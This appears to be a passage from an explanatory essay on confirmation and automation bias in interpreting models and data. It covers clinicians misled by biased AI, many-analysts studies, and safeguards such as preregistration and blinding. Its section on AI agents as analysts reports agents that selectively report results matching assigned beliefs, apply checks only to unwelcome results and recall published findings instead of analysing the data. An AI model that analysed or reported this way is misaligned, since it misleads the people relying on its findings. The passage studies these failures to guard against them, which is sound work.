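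Most features in a census have some connection with income, so a scrambled ranking can look plausible, and people might reject a stranger one more often. People who had used machine learning for longer read the graphs more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. Participants also read the additive model's graphs more accurately than SHAP's, which supports Rudin's preference for readable models. Still, the person who thought the spike at 38 made sense was looking at an additive model. Kaur (2024) cites several other studies in which both practitioners and ordinary users misjudged models even with such tools.

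### Clinicians with a biased assistant

In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They assessed two patients without help and were right 73.0% of the time. They then assessed six with predictions from an AI model, which the researchers had made systematically biased for three of the patients. About half the clinicians also saw explanations that marked parts of the X-ray. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points:

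| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This gave the clinicians a reason to distrust the biased predictions, but the explanations recovered only about 2.3 points of the loss. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations might have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse, but they very probably didn't recover all of it.

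Later studies found similar results. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people reading X-rays saw heatmaps and an AI system's prediction. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the system was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant.

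Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

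Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. It is almost the opposite of reading one's own expectations into a result, because the clinicians gave up judgements that were often right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of 57 studies. People can also trust a model too little, and the same paper found cases where clinicians dismissed alerts.

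### Twenty-nine teams and one question

Analysts' expectations can affect their conclusions more when they choose the method themselves. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. All the teams had the same records of 2,053 players and 3,147 referees, but each chose its own statistical method and control variables.

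Twenty teams found a statistically significant link between players' skin tone and red cards, and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The median was 1.31, meaning the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with very dark skin than for those with very light skin. The range exaggerates the disagreement, since 26 of the 29 estimates were between 0.89 and 1.48. The highest estimate was very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66.

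Still, the teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and some of these choices may have determined their results. Several teams that found no significant link had controlled for the player's club and league. The records gave only the club at the time of data collection, although many players had probably changed clubs during their careers.

Neither the analysts' prior beliefs, nor their expertise, nor other teams' ratings of their methods readily explained their results. Honest experts can therefore disagree even if none of them is seeing what they hoped to see.

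In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and many colleagues (2026) checked whether such disagreement is typical. At least five analysts reanalysed the data behind each of 100 published claims. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an unclear one, and 2% found the opposite. For 34 of the claims, every analyst agreed with the original. If each analyst had the same 74% chance of agreeing on every claim, all five would agree only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵), so some claims are more likely to be confirmed than others. Claims from experiments held up better than those from observational data, which most machine learning models learn from.

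Beliefs might matter more on political questions. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) studied 158 researchers in 71 teams who gave their views on immigration policy before analysing whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. An earlier version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reports that teams in favour of immigration found more positive effects and teams against it found more negative ones. But in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl reply that the result depends on a coding error that in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis.

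### AI agents as analysts

Researchers can assign political beliefs to AI agents, which they can't do with people. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each agent a short statement of belief and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models, in ten rounds of ten, and reported one. On the immigration question, agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite effects, and their average estimates differed by 0.020. When the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with people's attitudes, the estimates still differed by 0.008. Because the scrambled data contained no real effect, this remaining difference is strong evidence of bias. Miao and colleagues also compare the 0.020 with a gap of 0.028 between human teams, but the human figure comes from the disputed immigration experiment.

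Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used AI agents to run nearly 5,000 analyses on three datasets, including the red-card records. Telling agents to look for supporting results made a large difference, while telling them that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest one. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest such instruction than when the researchers called it implausible. Miao's agents had 100 models to choose from, and the gap between the agents was close to zero in the first round, so a belief may have little effect until an agent has had many chances to act on it.

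In pilot runs, some of Bertran's agents recalled the published red-card findings instead of analysing the data, a mistake that a person who had never heard of the study couldn't make.

Agents can also disagree even when they aren't assigned a belief. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found different results between runs with identical settings, though it tested only one task. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents the same stock market data and six hypotheses. The agents disagreed because of the same kinds of choices that people make, but over a narrower range. On trading volume, whether an agent counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation in the estimates. Reviews by other AI agents hardly changed the spread. Showing agents the five top-rated reports reduced it greatly, largely because the agents imitated them. Agreement among AI analysts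 is therefore weak evidence if they have read the same reports or share the same habits.

Language models that name a network's internal features also produce plausible names for the features of random networks. Giving the naming model a false hint about the cue would show whether such hints bias its names too.

### How a belief becomes a finding

Miao and colleagues logged each agent's reasoning, and the logs show confirmation bias. Two agents got nearly the same negative estimate from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to add controls. Either response would be reasonable if applied to every result, but it is biased to demand a further check only when the result is unwelcome.

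Stopping at the first satisfying answer has a similar effect. The data scientist who said that the spike at 38 "makes sense" stopped after one look. Suppose each reasonable analysis is equally likely to support or contradict an analyst's belief. If she tries up to three and stops as soon as one supports it, she will find support seven times out of eight. The real figure would be lower, because analyses of the same data tend to agree.

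People can also pick one striking example from many dull ones. If 5% of a network's saliency maps highlight a suspicious feature by chance, someone who looks through 30 independent maps has a 79% chance of finding at least one to show colleagues. Miao's agents did something similar when they chose what to report. Their final analysis was closer to the assigned belief than the average analysis in the last round.

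A plausible explanation makes it easier to stop looking for others. For example, the averaged faces fitted the hormone theory of sexual orientation, but makeup and camera angles could also explain them.

### Writing predictions down and hiding the hypothesis

Analysts can guard against reading their own expectations into an explanation by writing down their prediction and method before they see the result, a practice called preregistration. Someone who suspects that a network relies on the type of scanner could write that its AUC will fall to about 0.5 on images from a single scanner type. If the AUC stays at 0.9, the analyst can't easily claim to have expected that.

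Bertran and colleagues provide some evidence that a written plan helps. They gave AI agents one human team's plan for the red-card data, and the agents' estimates stayed close to that team's. A partial plan may not be enough, because Miao's agents still diverged when the researchers fixed only the quantity to estimate. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 recorded choices in Bertran's study didn't fit a standard list, so a plan based on such a list could leave out something important. These experiments tested plans for statistical analysis, not predictions about saliency maps or features, so they support using preregistration there only indirectly. A plan can also commit everyone to a bad target, such as "sent to collections".

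Another safeguard is blinding, or keeping the hypothesis from the people who make the judgements. In the red-card study, two people who didn't know the research question rated the players' skin tone from photographs, and their ratings correlated at .92. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked strangers to describe the morphed faces for a similar reason, to avoid reading their own expectations into them. Blinding keeps raters from favouring the hypothesis, but they can still share a prejudice that happens to match it.

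Blinding is less useful when the reviewer sees only the finished report. Miao and colleagues showed 40 of the agents' analyses to reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields. The reviewers didn't know which belief the agent had or that it was an AI, and they couldn't see the 99 analyses it had left out. For 31 of the 40 analyses, most of the assigned reviewers found no major error.

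To reveal those alternatives, Miao and colleagues use AI agents to generate thousands of reasonable analyses and calculate

m = 2 × min(share of results ≤ t, share of results ≥ t)

where t is the reported result. If 30 of 2,000 analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, m is 0.03. A low value shows that the result is unusual, but not that it is wrong. If 100 analysts trusted the lender's branch records and one checked them against bank statements, the one who checked might well have the lowest value.

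Gao and Xiao try to judge the choices in a published study before anyone knows their effect. In their system, one agent lists the possible choices and another rates whether each is valid. The system then runs all the valid combinations. It rated the main choice invalid in three of the ten studies they applied it to. An expert would need to check those ratings, but the process costs only tens of dollars per study.

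### Broken explanations and fresh data

Scrambling explanations, as Kaur did, can test whether readers respond to their content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) likewise gave doctors randomly shuffled reasons for a recommended dose in ten cases, without telling them the reasons had been shuffled. Dead-salmon controls apply the same kind of test to the analysis itself by running it on a network with random weights.

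A team could easily run the same test on its own saliency maps by showing a colleague 20 pairs, each with one map from the trained network and one from a random network, and asking which came from the trained network. Someone who can't tell the difference will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. A good score shows that something in the maps depends on training, but not that the colleague has named the right cue. If the colleague scores poorly, the team has a reason to ignore their interpretations of the maps.

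*Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (Allen, Gan and Zheng, 2023) reviews ways to check whether a cue someone has named is real. One is to split the data, look for cues in one part and test them on the other. If an analyst examines 200 candidate cues, none of them real, with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, about ten will look real by luck. When the analyst tests those ten on the second part, an average of 0.5 will pass. Splitting the data removes most lucky findings, but not faults that both parts share.

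Allen and colleagues also suggest trying several kinds of model to see whether they lead to the same interpretation. Agreement is encouraging, but if the interpretations differ, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong.

A warning may also help people resist a model's mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports three experiments in which participants classified tissue images with help from a biased AI. Participants adopted less of its bias when they were warned. The diseases and images were fictitious, so doctors treating real patients may react differently.

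### Who proposes the explanation?

None of these safeguards produces an explanation to test. A participant in Kaur's study said that without a hypothesis "it's hard to evaluate what the tool tells me". An analyst who knew nothing about hospitals might never have guessed why asthma seemed to protect people. Even Gao and Xiao, whose agents do most of the work, leave people to set the scope and decide what a fragile result means.

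Knowing enough to propose an explanation doesn't make someone a reliable judge of it. Very experienced radiologists still followed many wrong suggestions, and Aczel and colleagues found no visible link between analysts' self-rated expertise and whether they reached the original result. In Gao and Xiao's project, AI reviewers found the substantive errors before the human reviewers did.

It therefore makes sense to let experts suggest causes freely and have someone else test them. Hospital records could contradict the doctors' explanation for the asthma pattern. Another doctor's agreement would be much weaker evidence, because that doctor had probably learned the same things about asthma.
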